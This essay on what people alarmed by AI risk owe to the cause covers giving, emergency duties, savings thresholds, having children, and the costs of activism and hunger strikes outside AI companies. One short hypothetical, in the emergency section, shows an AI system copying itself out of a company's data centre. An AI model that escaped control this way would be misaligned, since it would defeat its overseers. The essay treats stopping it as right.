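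Jordan Walters considers a different kind of competing claim, spending on the dead. In *Longtermism and its Limits* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, he asks how people who want to protect the future can justify it. The average American funeral costs $7,000 to $12,000, and the funeral business takes in over $39 billion a year, more than 20 times what the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

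Walters imagines an "indifference pill" that would remove all grief and remembrance and leave a person free to concentrate on future generations. He thinks most people would refuse it, and that their refusal suggests we owe something to the dead as well as to the living and the unborn. He admits this is only an appeal to intuition. The argument is a persuasive reason to leave a campaign meeting for a grandmother's funeral, but a much weaker reason to spend $12,000 on the funeral when a family could mourn her just as sincerely for $2,000 and save two lives with the difference.

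### Caring without keeping accounts

So far, the woman has mostly been asking how much she may keep. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic, distrusts that framing. In *Care and demandingness* (2021), he points out that people don't usually reject facts, or advice about their own interests, because they would be burdensome if true. A driver who took a wrong turn an hour ago gains nothing by deciding that going back would be too demanding. If morality is largely a matter of caring about things, he argues, we have no guarantee that protecting them will require little of us.

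He accepts that limits make more sense if moral duties are rules that people agree to live by, because few people will follow a rule that is too demanding. He also thinks people's hesitation about extreme sacrifice can reflect wisdom that they can't put into words, and he worries that people who feel guilty will use arguments like his to bully themselves.

In *Wholehearted choices and "morality as taxes"*, Carlsmith retells Singer's story without the accusation. He imagines setting off on an autumn walk he has looked forward to all week. He notices some commotion by a distant river, can't see what it is, and walks on. Later he learns that a man drowned there, pinned under machinery, while his wife, his son and three others tried to lift it. One more person might have been enough. Carlsmith mainly wishes he had gone to the river. He would gladly trade the walk for the man's life, and he hardly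 thinks about whether he was obliged to help.

Someone who treats morality as a tax might instead be glad that he couldn't see the river clearly, because he could continue his walk. Similarly, a teacher who dreads what she might owe has a reason not to read about AI at all. She has less reason to avoid the subject if she asks what she would want to do for the people in danger.

One reader objects that the story changes completely if there is always another man under another machine and the walker never sees the woods again. A second reader imagines wrecking a $5,000 car to save a pedestrian from a swerving driver. This reader would do it once, and probably twice, but by the third time would drive on and start asking why nobody had built a pavement.

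Carlsmith's approach lets the woman refuse to give more without hoping to hear that the danger was never real, though it doesn't tell her how much is enough. She can picture the 820 people as clearly as she pictures her children at bedtime, and still decide to keep her job and give one evening a week.

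## How far to change ordinary life when the danger may be near

A woman who keeps her job and gives one evening a week to AI risk is assuming that she has years to help. If the shortest forecasts are right, she may have only about fifty evenings before AI companies and governments make the most important decisions. People who believe those forecasts often call AI risk an emergency, which can make it seem strange to keep paying into a pension.

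### What makes something an emergency

Singer thinks emergencies create no special duties. In *The ethics of emergencies*, Sterri and Moen (2020) start by noting that most people disagree. Most think it is clearly wrong to let a child drown to save $3,000 worth of clothes and electronics, but not clearly wrong to keep $3,000 that would save a child if given to a malaria charity.

Sterri and Moen argue that emergency duties work like an informal insurance scheme. If thieves steal one car in a hundred each year and a car costs $10,000, every owner can pay $100 a year so that nobody has to find $10,000 at once. People can't sign a contract with every stranger who might be sitting nearby when they choke in a restaurant. Instead, everyone accepts a rule that you help whoever is in sudden danger near you. Your willingness to help is your premium, and in return you can expect to be rescued if you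 need it. Someone who walks past a child drowning in a pond benefits from this rule without following it.

The comparison also explains why the duty has limits. Car insurance doesn't cover car washes, because every car needs washing and drivers would take less care to keep their cars clean if it did. Emergency duties likewise make sense only for dangers that are serious, rare and unexpected, and that the people nearby have to deal with at once. If you find an executive by the road with a broken leg, you have to drive him to the hospital, but not to his board meeting, even if the meeting is closer and he convinces you that it matters more.

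Within those limits, the duty can be very expensive. Sterri and Moen see good reasons not to cap how much property a person must give up to save a life, partly because rescuers have no time to calculate the cost and the community can repay them afterwards.

An AI catastrophe would certainly be serious, and one that killed everyone could happen only once. But it fits the other conditions badly. People have predicted it for decades, so it would hardly be unexpected, and someone who happens to be nearby can seldom prevent it. Experts also disagree about whether the danger from AI has arrived, whereas anyone can see that a child is drowning.

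Treating it as insurance has a bigger problem. Insurance works because losses hit a few people at a time and leave everyone else able to pay. If thieves took every car in the country on one night, the premiums would replace one in a hundred. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to carry out the rescue or return the favour later. The scheme couldn't protect a woman from that, so she isn't cheating it by doing nothing about AI.

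This may only mean that some emergency duties have nothing to do with insurance. If a lifeboat carrying twenty people is filling with water, the danger threatens all of them at once, and they still all have to bail. But unlike most people who worry about AI, the people in the lifeboat can see that bailing helps, and they will be either safe or drowned within a day or two.

A few people could face an AI emergency that resembles an ordinary one. Suppose a technician on the night shift sees an AI system copying itself out of her company's data centre, and she can cut the connection. Because nobody else can act in time, she should cut it, even if she loses her job.

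Sterri and Moen think institutions usually handle constant or predictable dangers better than individual rescuers do. People who had to rush to every need they knew about would find it very hard to be friends, parents or useful workers. This is nearly the opposite of Ashford's view that we live in a constant emergency and must accept its demands. But Sterri and Moen allow that people may have a separate duty to give away a substantial part of their income, so their argument doesn't refute Singer. They object only to treating what we owe a drowning child as evidence of equally strong duties elsewhere. So someone who would ruin a suit to save the child needs a further reason to quit her job over AI.

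### How long it lasts and what would help

Anna Salamon, who co-founded an organisation that runs workshops on clear thinking, met many people who had put parts of their lives on hold because of AI. In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), she proposed two principles for them.

How much of ordinary life to suspend depends on how long the emergency will last. People can get more done for a while by skipping meals, sleep and exercise, running up credit card debt or calling in favours from friends, but each of these leaves them worse off later. Skipping sleep may make sense for someone with five hours to solve a problem, but someone with a year will get more done by sleeping properly.

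How far to change ordinary life also depends on how well a person knows what would help. A man who will lose his home unless he pays the mortgage knows exactly what to do, and it may be worth working very long hours at a dull job that leaves him too tired to think. If he doesn't know what would solve his problem, he does better to keep his health, friends, curiosity and range of skills, because he can't tell which of them he will need.

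In 2022 Salamon would not have been very surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years, or more than thirty years later. She advised most people to build lasting abilities instead of exhausting themselves, partly because of this uncertainty but more because she thought nobody had an accurate idea of how to make AI safe. She had seen people wear themselves out in machine learning internships chosen almost at random, because they thought AI risk required it.

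Timelines are much shorter now. Jurkovic thinks the median date for superintelligence, if nobody slows down, is perhaps early 2028. Someone who agrees with him that the next six to twelve months may be decisive could spend a year putting off a kitchen renovation, passing up a promotion and turning down most invitations. But if she also gave up sleep, exercise and time with her children, she would probably become less useful well before the year was over.

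It is harder to say whether people now know better what would help. Jurkovic's advice to press for a pause is far more specific than any guidance Salamon had. But people who agree about the danger still disagree about this remedy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote at the end of November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, although he said the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied the next day that AI research should pause as soon as possible. A volunteer who lobbies Anthropic for a pause is therefore asking for something its chief executive has just publicly rejected.

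Under Salamon's principles, how much of ordinary life to suspend depends on the person. A Sacramento lobbyist who already knows the legislators and their staff can say what she would do on Monday morning, so she has good reason to suspend a lot this year. A teacher who would spend her first three months finding out whom to call has much less reason to do so.

Some people also like emergencies. One reader of Salamon's essay realised he was drawn to situations where every move is forced, because in them he no longer had to weigh anything up or take responsibility for the rest of his life. He also noticed that anyone who persuades others that their cause is an emergency quickly gets a lot of help, so people probably declare more emergencies than there are.

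Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, tries not to turn distress into dramatic, badly chosen behaviour. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), he calls going mad as the world ends a cliché and says an intelligent character wouldn't behave that way. He doubts that his methods will work for many other people.

Salamon accepts that fear of AI can help people by waking them up to what they care about. She would distinguish this from burnout by looking at how they live. People who have woken up make friends, exercise and try new things, while those who are burning out live on stimulants in a house nobody would want to live in and say they have no time to read.

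### One full-time year or ten part-time ones

The case for a short, intense effort is that help may be worth much more before the important decisions than after them. If AI companies are about to hand their research over to AI, a campaigner who wins a pause next summer may save everyone, while one who isn't ready until 2030 may find that people no longer control what happens. Many people can also recover from giving up a year. People take years out to travel, study or look after a parent, and most find work again.

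How far to change ordinary life depends on how likely the next year is to decide the outcome. Suppose a woman can work full-time on reducing AI risk for the coming year, about 2,000 hours, but must then stop to rebuild her savings. She could instead work ten hours a week, about 500 hours a year, for ten years.

| | Hours that count if the first year settles it | Hours that count if it takes ten years |
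|---|---|---|
| One full-time year | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Ten hours a week | 500 | 5,000 |

If every hour is equally useful, the full-time year is better only when the chance that the first year decides the outcome is above two-thirds. That is higher than most of the alarming forecasts. Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry doesn't slow down. But if an hour in the first year does twice as much good as a later one, perhaps because legislators are writing their first serious AI laws, the threshold falls to one-third and the choice becomes very close.

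The comparison also changes if she would otherwise give only one evening a week. Ten years of evenings come to about 1,500 hours, so the full-time year provides more hours whatever happens. The case against the full-time year then depends on what she would lose, including $60,000 in pay and possibly her job, and on whether she would use the hours well.

Lifland wants a pause immediately, but he has a different reason to be careful about an all-out effort. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. A pause would be the start of that slowdown. If campaigners spent all their savings and exhausted themselves winning a pause in June 2027, other people would have to negotiate the agreement, defend it and check that everyone kept to it.

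People can also keep extending an emergency. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, compares talk about AI to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually repeats. He suggests that if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in June 2025, people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He likens this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell an investment if it falls to a preset price.

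AI has advanced so much since then that 2028 is unlikely to feel like mid-2025, so his exact condition probably won't be met. Fixing a date in advance is still useful. A teacher who wants to campaign full-time could ask for unpaid leave until September and, before she has friends in the campaign, write down what would make her extend it. If her school refuses the leave, she has to weigh the campaign against losing her job, which is a much bigger sacrifice than one year's pay.

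### Staying ready for a normal future

In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, answered questions from people frightened by AI. He thought that if anyone built AGI soon, it would very likely wipe out everything of value. He still advised readers to keep living a normal life and preparing for a normal future.

He told them to keep saving most of what they otherwise would, and not to take on a lot of debt except for a mortgage. Someone who borrows money due in 2033 and means to repay it has to start preparing now, so she hasn't gained much. He thought people could sensibly move the things they most wanted to do a little earlier, but he expected that giving up on the future and only enjoying themselves would feel empty within a year. He also advised them to keep their jobs for now and stay healthy and flexible, partly because they might later get a chance to help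 and would need money and energy to take it.

The argument rests mostly on two claims. One is that people can't gain much by sacrificing a normal future, because the second expensive holiday adds less than the first. The other is that they will still be alive when their debts come due. Even the most extreme forecasts he had seen in 2023 gave a high chance of doom within ten years, which was long enough for that to happen.

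Readers have since complained that the advice needs updating. One wanted to send it to a friend who had just realized how serious the situation was, but thought it seemed out of date from the opening. In 2023, Mowshowitz had told people to take seriously the possibility that AI would stop improving not far above its level at the time. The reader now considered this less likely than world leaders recognizing the danger and finding a halfway sensible solution. Mowshowitz's suggestion that people learn to code has also aged badly, now that some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research. And for anyone who expects a catastrophe within two years, debts would come due too late to matter.

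The central advice doesn't depend on AI stalling, though, and Mowshowitz has repeated it for shorter timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He writes that a plan is bad if it assumes there is more time than that, or if it assumes the crucial events will come in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. He worries that some people have started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as a given rather than as one possibility.

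Some people plan with one set of assumptions at work and another at home. In *Personal AI Planning*, Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting dangerous pathogens, writes that he expects serious changes from AI within two to five years. He plans for this at work, because better AI will make it easier to design a pathogen, but mostly ignores it at home. He used past returns and electricity prices when he decided to get more solar panels, he books dance performances a year or more ahead, and he is raising his children for a world like that of the recent past.

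Kaufman admits that from one point of view this makes no sense, but there is a fairly good defence of it. The forecast gives him reason to change what he does at work, by getting a detection system running sooner, but it often doesn't favour any particular change at home. Cancelling next year's dances would leave him worse off if the world stayed normal and no better off if it didn't. *You will be OK* gives anxious readers similar advice. It says that they will most likely be fine, and that either way they should spend most of their time acting as if they will be.

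People can go too far in acting as if nothing will happen, because some preparations take little effort and are useful in many futures. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *AI 'prepping' for the medium term*, notes that on 2 December the UK advised people to open a second bank account in case a cyberattack shut down their first. Opening one takes about an hour and would help just as much if the bank's computers failed for an ordinary reason. Like almost all household preparations, it would not help in a catastrophe that killed everyone.

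### Whether to save for retirement

Nate Soares doesn't follow Mowshowitz's advice on saving. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligence, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (TechSpot, October 2026) reported that he had stopped saving because he thought AI might wipe out humanity within ten years. Soares said he still had a retirement account from his time at Google but hadn't paid into it for a decade, so his decision is older than the headline suggests. He also said that a catastrophe wasn't inevitable.

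Whether he is right to do this depends mostly on how likely he thinks it is that the money will be useless. Suppose a 40-year-old woman can spend a dollar now or invest it until she is 65, earning 4% a year after inflation.

1. After 25 years the dollar has grown to 1.04²⁵, or about $2.67.
2. If p is the chance that the money will be useless by then, the dollar is worth (1 − p) × $2.67 to her on average.
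3. If a dollar matters as much to her at 65 as it does now, saving is better when (1 − p) × 2.67 is more than 1.
4. So saving is better unless p is above about 62%.

This threshold is higher than many people would guess. A woman who thinks humanity has only an even chance of surviving until she retires should still save, because each dollar she saves is worth about $1.33 on average. The threshold is lower for older savers, whose money has less time to grow, and is about 32% for someone ten years from retirement.

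Her choice also depends on how long the danger will last. If Christiano's 10% risk for the coming year continued every year, the chance of a takeover within 25 years would be about 93%, and she should spend the money. If the danger passed after three years, the total chance would be 27%, and she should save. If the yearly risk stays constant, saving is better as long as that risk is below about 4%.

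A dollar often matters more in old age than it does now. In *Elon Musk, Worth More Than $900 Billion, Says Saving for Retirement Is Pointless*, Terzo (2026) asks readers to imagine living on a Social Security check of $2,095 a month, or about $25,000 a year. Economists often assume that a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. On that assumption, if the woman spends $50,000 a year now and would have only Social Security later, each dollar she saves would be worth about twice as much to her at 65 as it is now.

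| Value of a dollar at 65, compared with now | Saving is better unless the chance that the money is useless is above |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 25% |
| The same | 62% |
| Twice as much | 81% |
| Four times as much | 91% |

Someone with no other savings should therefore be almost certain of a catastrophe before she stops saving for retirement. Someone with a comfortable pension can stop when much less certain, because further saving would make her retirement only slightly more pleasant.

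Elon Musk reaches the same conclusion as Soares for the opposite reason. He said in October 2026 that saving for the distant future was pointless, because AI and robots would produce so much within 10 to 20 years that nobody would need retirement savings. If he is right, a dollar at 65 will be worth little, which lowers the threshold. A woman who sees a 30% chance of catastrophe and a 40% chance of Musk's abundance would put the chance of not needing her savings at 70%, so she should spend them unless she would be poor in the remaining 30%.

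Seven financial and technology experts disagreed with Musk and told workers to keep planning for retirement, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026). Varghese (2026), in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, points out that cheaper services matter less to a household than its pay and its biggest bills. For example, robots might make haircuts almost free without lowering the price of land in London.

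AI could also make savings more valuable. If it can do almost every job, people may no longer be able to live on their wages, and those who own shares or property may be much better off than those who don't. Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong readers in November, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* Both people who replied were against stopping. One thought that fear of a permanent underclass was no reason to save less. The other had become more careful with money, and argued that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years would still need a plan for the other 20%.

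That is true, but planning for the other 20% doesn't require saving at the usual rate. With an 80% chance that the money will be useless, saving is better than spending only if a dollar will matter nearly twice as much in retirement as it does now. A person that pessimistic could reasonably save enough to avoid poverty and spend the rest.

She can also pause her retirement saving without giving up on retirement. Suppose the woman of 40 normally saves $6,000 a year and stops for two years, either to donate the money or to live on it while she campaigns. At 65 she would have about $31,000 less. To make this up, she would have to save about $820 a year more after the pause, or somewhat more if she had also lost contributions from her employer. Emptying an existing account is worse, because in the United States she would usually pay tax on the money and a 10% penalty for withdrawing it early.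 But she could still use those savings in 2028 if she then had a much better opportunity to help.

### Having children

Mowshowitz told his readers in 2023 that they should still have children. He wrote that he would rather exist for a short time than never exist, and that children make their parents' lives better even if the world then ends. He also did not think most people would do much more for AI safety if they had no children, because there is a limit to how much creative work anyone can do in a day. He would consider an exception for the very few people in a unique position to help.

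Salamon also opposed shelving romance and children for the sake of AI risk. She suspected that people who put aside their deepest personal goals lose some of their ability to care about anything. She said this was probably her hardest opinion to justify, because it came partly from her own experience and from watching others.

Some of Mowshowitz's readers disagreed. One would have loved to have healthy children but expected them to die early. Another feared a future worse than death, in which AI keeps people alive and makes them suffer. Someone replied that most people on the forum seemed to consider this very unlikely. A third reader argued that accepting a risk for yourself by staying alive is different from imposing it on someone new.

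The fear that a child might die young is a weaker reason not to have children than it first seems. For most of history, close to half of all children died before they grew up, and few people now think that parents wronged those children by having them. A child who dies in a catastrophe after eight happy years loses a great deal, but it is hard to believe that those years were not worth having. The fear of extreme suffering is different, because such suffering could make a life worse than never being born. Anyone who thought it likely would have a strong reason not to have children, but a very small chance of it has to be weighed against a much larger chance of a good life.

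For many people, the decision is whether to delay having a child. A couple aged 28 who think the next two years will be decisive lose little by waiting, and they may know much more in 2029, but a couple aged 38 could lose their only chance. The shortest forecasts are therefore a reasonable argument for a young couple to delay. They are a poor reason for an older couple to risk never having a child, because they may soon turn out to be wrong. Couples who delay could give the money and some of the time they save to a campaign, but most people who delay for this reason will not change the outcome.

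Parents also wonder what to tell the children they have. Mowshowitz wouldn't hide the danger from his, but saw no use in telling them they might not grow up. One mother on the forum said her daughter, who was about four, had learned how the dinosaurs died and sometimes went to the window to look for asteroids, but didn't seem upset.

### If the risk is 2%, 20% or 50%

A writer who does some work related to AI risk has argued that the risk should hardly change anyone's life plans. He starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and divides it by five, because elaborate predictions about the distant future often go wrong. He compares the resulting 2% with an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash (about 1%), of an opioid overdose (1.5%) or of cancer (14%). Nobody decides against having a child because the child might one day take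 heroin. So he thinks people should wear a seat belt and put some money into a retirement account.

This is sensible advice for someone who believes the 2%, but dividing by five is hard to justify. Predictions can be wrong in either direction, and the forecasts Todd checked that proved too slow are a reason not to assume that any alarming claim about AI is exaggerated. One reader expected from the title an argument that would work even for people who thought the risk was high, and was confused to find an argument that it was low.

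At 20%, the risk is no longer comparable to that of car crashes. It is higher than the chance of dying of cancer, which mostly kills people late in life, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill a woman of 40 and her children on the same day. Someone whose doctor gave her a 20% chance of dying within ten years would probably write a will, see more of her parents and take the trip she had been putting off. She would probably also keep her job and pension. The savings calculation supports this, because each dollar she saved for 25 years would still be worth about $2.13 on average.

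At 50%, saving is still better than spending if a dollar matters equally at both ages, but the average return falls from 4% a year to about 1.2%. She could reasonably work fewer hours, spend more on her family and choose a career she would enjoy now over one whose rewards come in twenty years. She would still be unwise to borrow money she couldn't repay, because there would be a 50% chance that she had to repay it.

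How much she should do about the danger depends on how much she can reduce it, which these percentages don't measure. If she can't reduce a 50% risk, it is a reason to take the trip sooner but not to join a campaign. A 2% risk could justify a year of full-time work if she could cut it by one in ten million.

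## What activism and career change cost and give the person

A woman who gives up her job for a year to campaign loses $60,000 in pay. If the gap also leaves her pay 3% lower for the next 25 years, she loses another $45,000. The other harms are harder to measure. Her professional standing and her sleep may suffer. She may drift away from friends who don't share her fears, or find that she can no longer talk about anything else. If she breaks the law at a protest, she could get a criminal record. But she may also make close friends, learn to speak in public and stop feeling helpless.

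Researchers have studied these effects since the 1960s, mostly in people who campaigned on civil rights, war or the environment. They have hardly studied people who work on AI risk.

### Twenty years after Freedom Summer

In the summer of 1964, hundreds of American college students went to Mississippi to help Black residents register to vote. Members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers just as the project began. The sociologist Doug McAdam later used the project's application forms to compare 212 people who had gone with 118 who had applied but stayed home. The two groups had looked much alike on their forms, according to *McAdam, Doug. (1989) The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (2008), a summary on a course blog.

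By the 1980s, the volunteers had divorced more often and earned less than the people who had stayed at home, but they were also more active in politics. They had started their careers later, and many had looked for jobs in activism. Milan's *Personal costs of activism* quotes McAdam's judgement that the volunteers had kept their ideals and had become more isolated over the years because of them.

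This comparison is better evidence than one with the general public, because everyone in it had wanted to go. But 118 of them stayed home, perhaps because of a worried father or second thoughts about the danger. The same pressure or caution could also have steered them into steadier careers.

Activists also lost some of the income because they preferred lower-paid work. Vestergren, Drury and Hammar Chiriac (2016) reviewed 57 papers in *The biographical consequences of protest and activism* and found that former activists more often chose academic, social or creative work, which pays less. A woman who would rather run a youth club than a bank has chosen the lower pay, unlike a banker who can't get back into banking.

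Only six of the 57 papers had any measurements from before people became active, so most can't separate the effects of activism from differences that already existed between activists and other people. Nearly all the evidence on marriage and children comes from people who were young in the 1960s, when family life was changing for everyone. The effects also differed between men and women. In one reviewed study, women who had been activists did better at work than other women, while male former activists struggled. *Gendered Outcomes* (2006), which used a national random sample, generally found stronger effects on women's jobs, marriages and childbearing than on men's.

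McAdam doubts that his results apply to other kinds of service. He later studied Teach For America, which sends graduates to teach in poor schools for two years. Hamilton College's *Doug McAdam Speaks on the Civic Effects of Teach For America* reports that people who finished the programme were slightly less likely to vote or give money to activist organisations than people who had turned down a place. McAdam thought Freedom Summer had changed people because it overturned their view of America and because radical organisers sent them home to continue the struggle. If he is right, writing letters about AI one evening a week probably won't change someone much, though moving to Berkeley to live among campaigners might.

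### Whether activists are happier

In *When does activism benefit well-being?*, Malte Klar and Tim Kasser surveyed students, then compared American activists with similar people who weren't activists. Activism was associated with higher wellbeing in both surveys, but cheerful people may have more energy for campaigning. To test this, Klar and Kasser had some students write to their cafeteria about the ethics of its food and others write about how it tasted. Those who wrote about ethics felt more energetic afterwards, but their general wellbeing was hardly any different. We can't learn much about the effects of years of campaigning from an experiment in which people wrote one letter.

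The best recent evidence comes from *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action* (Thompson, Curtin and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 241 people in the UK aged 16 to 35 three times over a year. Of these, 151 were environmental activists or volunteers. The table compares the activists and volunteers with participants who weren't involved but had the same score at the start. Each row uses a different scale, and "unclear" marks differences small enough to be chance.

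| | Difference after 6 months | Difference after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 5.6 higher | 2.2 higher |
| Connection to other people | 6.4 higher | 0.2 lower (unclear) |
| Hope about the climate | 11.1 higher | 1.9 higher (unclear) |
| Anxiety and depression | 3.7 lower | 1.1 lower (unclear) |
| Distress about the climate | 5.4 higher | 4.2 lower (unclear) |
| Disruption of daily life by climate worries | 0.7 lower (unclear) | 5.5 lower |

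For the first six months, the people who were active felt better overall but worse about the climate. This is plausible, since people who spend more time working on a danger will think about it more. By the end of the year, climate worries disrupted their sleep, work and relationships less than they did other people's. But most of the early gains had faded, and the remaining advantage in wellbeing was barely statistically significant.

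The researchers had no measurements from before these people became active, so they couldn't tell how becoming active had affected them. Only 127 of the 241 participants answered the last survey. The researchers adjusted for this, but the results could still make activism look better for people than it is if those who burned out were more likely to stop replying. The six-month survey took place during the hottest year on record, when British courts were giving some activists long prison sentences, which may explain part of the extra distress.

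In a much smaller study, *The paradox of action*, Geyton and Cole (2026) asked 29 Black women in the United States who were already activists to take part in activism of their choice over two months. The women's distress fell, but so did their sense that their lives had meaning. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the activism caused either change.

### Friends, skills and feeling less helpless

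Many activists say the people are the best part of activism. When campaigners tried to stop a road through Wanstead in east London in the 1990s, one resident told researchers, after years of living there, that they had never felt such a sense of community. The resident had made friends of all ages, but had also found that some old acquaintances didn't care about the road at all.

Campaigning can also pull people away from their friends. A woman who campaigned over the illnesses of Gulf War veterans said she and her old friends could still talk about their children's schools, but no longer had much in common because she was fighting everything. One of the young British activists copes by giving the cause as much energy as possible for part of the time and then cutting off from it completely. Someone who keeps up a choir or an allotment also has something left if the campaign fails, or if AI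 can soon do the work they retrained for.

Some skills remain useful after a campaign ends. Freedom Summer volunteers learned organising skills that they used in later movements. Vestergren and colleagues also describe a Chinese factory worker who planned to go from room to room by himself collecting signatures for a petition. An experienced organiser warned him that the managers would ignore it unless a large part of the 10,000 workers signed, and he began asking her how to run a proper petition drive. A teacher who learns to chair a meeting or brief a politician can also use those skills at her school.

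Activism also seems to relieve helplessness. In the British discussion groups, young people who weren't involved in climate work often said they felt powerless, and some had stopped thinking about the subject. Activists felt just as angry and afraid, but they could act on those feelings. A person who lies awake worrying about AI may therefore sleep better after joining a group even if the group achieves little, so her relief isn't good evidence that the work is useful.

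### Burnout

Burnout is the emotional exhaustion that comes from years of demanding work for other people. In a 1980 study by Lawson and Barton, 38% of participants in a movement felt they gave up more than they gained, and burned out. Cher Weixia Chen and Paul Gorski later interviewed human rights and social justice activists who had burned out. Many described groups in which looking after yourself seemed selfish, so they hid how tired they were. These interviews help explain burnout but don't show how common it is, because Chen and Gorski chose only people who had burned out.

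Losing also wears people down. In Wanstead, police evicted protesters and workers felled a tree the protesters had been trying to save. Some of the protesters felt less able to change anything afterwards than they had before. Of 37 experienced activists in another study, 18 talked about discouragement, fear or disappointment. Some animal rights campaigners kept going despite repeated losses by thinking about how many people had now heard of the issue.

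People who work on AI risk may find defeat harder to bear than other activists do. They see AI get more capable almost every month, whatever they do, and many believe that losing would kill their families. They may well burn out faster too, but nobody seems to have published a good survey of burnout or distress among them. Benton writes that many of his former colleagues at Anthropic are terrified of the systems they are building, but this is one man's impression of one company.

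### Changing careers

Most people who want a full-time job in AI safety first face rejection. An applicant with a 3% chance at each of ten fellowships, which is better than the chance at many of them, would have about a 26% chance of getting at least one if the results were independent. In practice, the strongest applicants win several places, so an average applicant's chances are worse. At 15 hours per application, applying to all ten would take 150 hours, as much time as volunteering for a campaign one evening a week for a year.

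Nobody seems to have tracked what happens to people who are turned down. The career changers who write about their experience are mostly those who succeeded, so their stories will give newcomers too hopeful a picture. Fellowship organisers could find out more by copying McAdam's method. They already have the application forms, and in five years they could compare the people who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Until someone does this, a doctor or teacher considering resigning can only guess how likely she is to find paid work in the field, or to get her old job back.

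The effect on pay depends on which job a person leaves and which they take. A university researcher who gets one of METR's best-paid posts may earn much more, while a lawyer who joins a small campaign group will probably take a large pay cut. Reliable figures for the average career changer don't seem to exist.

Joe Benton was in an unusually good position when he left Anthropic, because he could move to METR and stay in the same field. He gave up his place inside the company for work that he thinks could help outsiders see what AI companies are doing. His essay doesn't mention salary or shares, but it describes how staying burdens people who want to do the right thing. They feel that if they stop, someone less conscientious will replace them, and that if they carry on, they may be helping to cause enormous harm.

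Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned in September. He gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies about ten weeks before it sold shares to the public, and in return he got a far larger audience. Booth (2026) told his story in the TIME article *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. It is unclear how much money Coxon gave up. Employees who leave a technology company usually keep the shares they have already earned, so resigning may have cost him less than it appears. Most people who quit a job over AI will not have shares to keep or get an interview in TIME.

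### Hunger strikes and arrests

Guido Reichstadter had run a jewellery business in Florida. Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, reports that he put a 20-year career on hold and moved to San Francisco in 2022 to warn people about advanced AI. On 1 September 2025, aged 45, he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. He took electrolytes and vitamins but no calories, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). He gave his reason in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*: "because we are in an emergency". He ended the strike after 30 days without getting what he had asked for, and it is unclear how his health and livelihood have fared since.

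Michaël Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind's offices in London that month, has said more about what he gained. He made a 22-minute documentary about the strike, and writes in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* that some DeepMind employees supported it from inside the company. Futurism reported that in 2026 he helped organise a protest by nearly 200 people outside Anthropic. Fasting seems to have given him a place in a movement, though he is describing his own decision and has good reason to view it favourably.

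Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. He wants the company to stop using AI to improve AI, stop training new models, spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and put a message titled "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. He would stop if any one of eight conditions were met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) describes how a second person joined him on the second day and several more sat with him at a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. He was still on strike on 2 December, his tenth day.

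Ferreira (2026) reports in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* that Callender may continue for more than 40 days and fast outside OpenAI next. Fasting that long would be extremely dangerous. Ten Irish republican prisoners died on hunger strike in 1981, one of them after only 46 days. People can suffer lasting damage well before then, and someone who eats too quickly after a long fast can die. Callender has said he will stop if his health falls below limits he has set. Deciding this in advance was wise, but a starving person may not judge well whether he has reached a limit. A doctor who knows those limits, and whom he has promised to obey, would protect him better.

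Breaking the law usually carries less risk to a person's health and more to their job. About a hundred people protested outside Anthropic on 19 November, the day the company went public, according to Digital Journal's *'We don't want to die'* (2026). *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that police arrested some of them. It is too early to know how the arrests will affect them. Even if prosecutors drop the charges, a protester may miss days of work to meet lawyers and attend hearings, and a conviction could end a teacher's career.

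Clashes with the authorities can also make protesters more willing to use violence. A year after the National Guard killed four students at Kent State University in 1970, researchers asked people whether the events had made them more or less inclined to violence. Of those who had demonstrated, 27% answered "much more", compared with 8% of people who had only watched. Few AI protesters will ever face soldiers, but being arrested may affect their judgement as well as leave them with an arrest record.

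*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgently people in AI safety talk and how open they are to drastic measures. Some may be timid. Others doubt that a fast or a blockade would help, and many have children, or a visa or job they can't risk losing.

### Who can afford it

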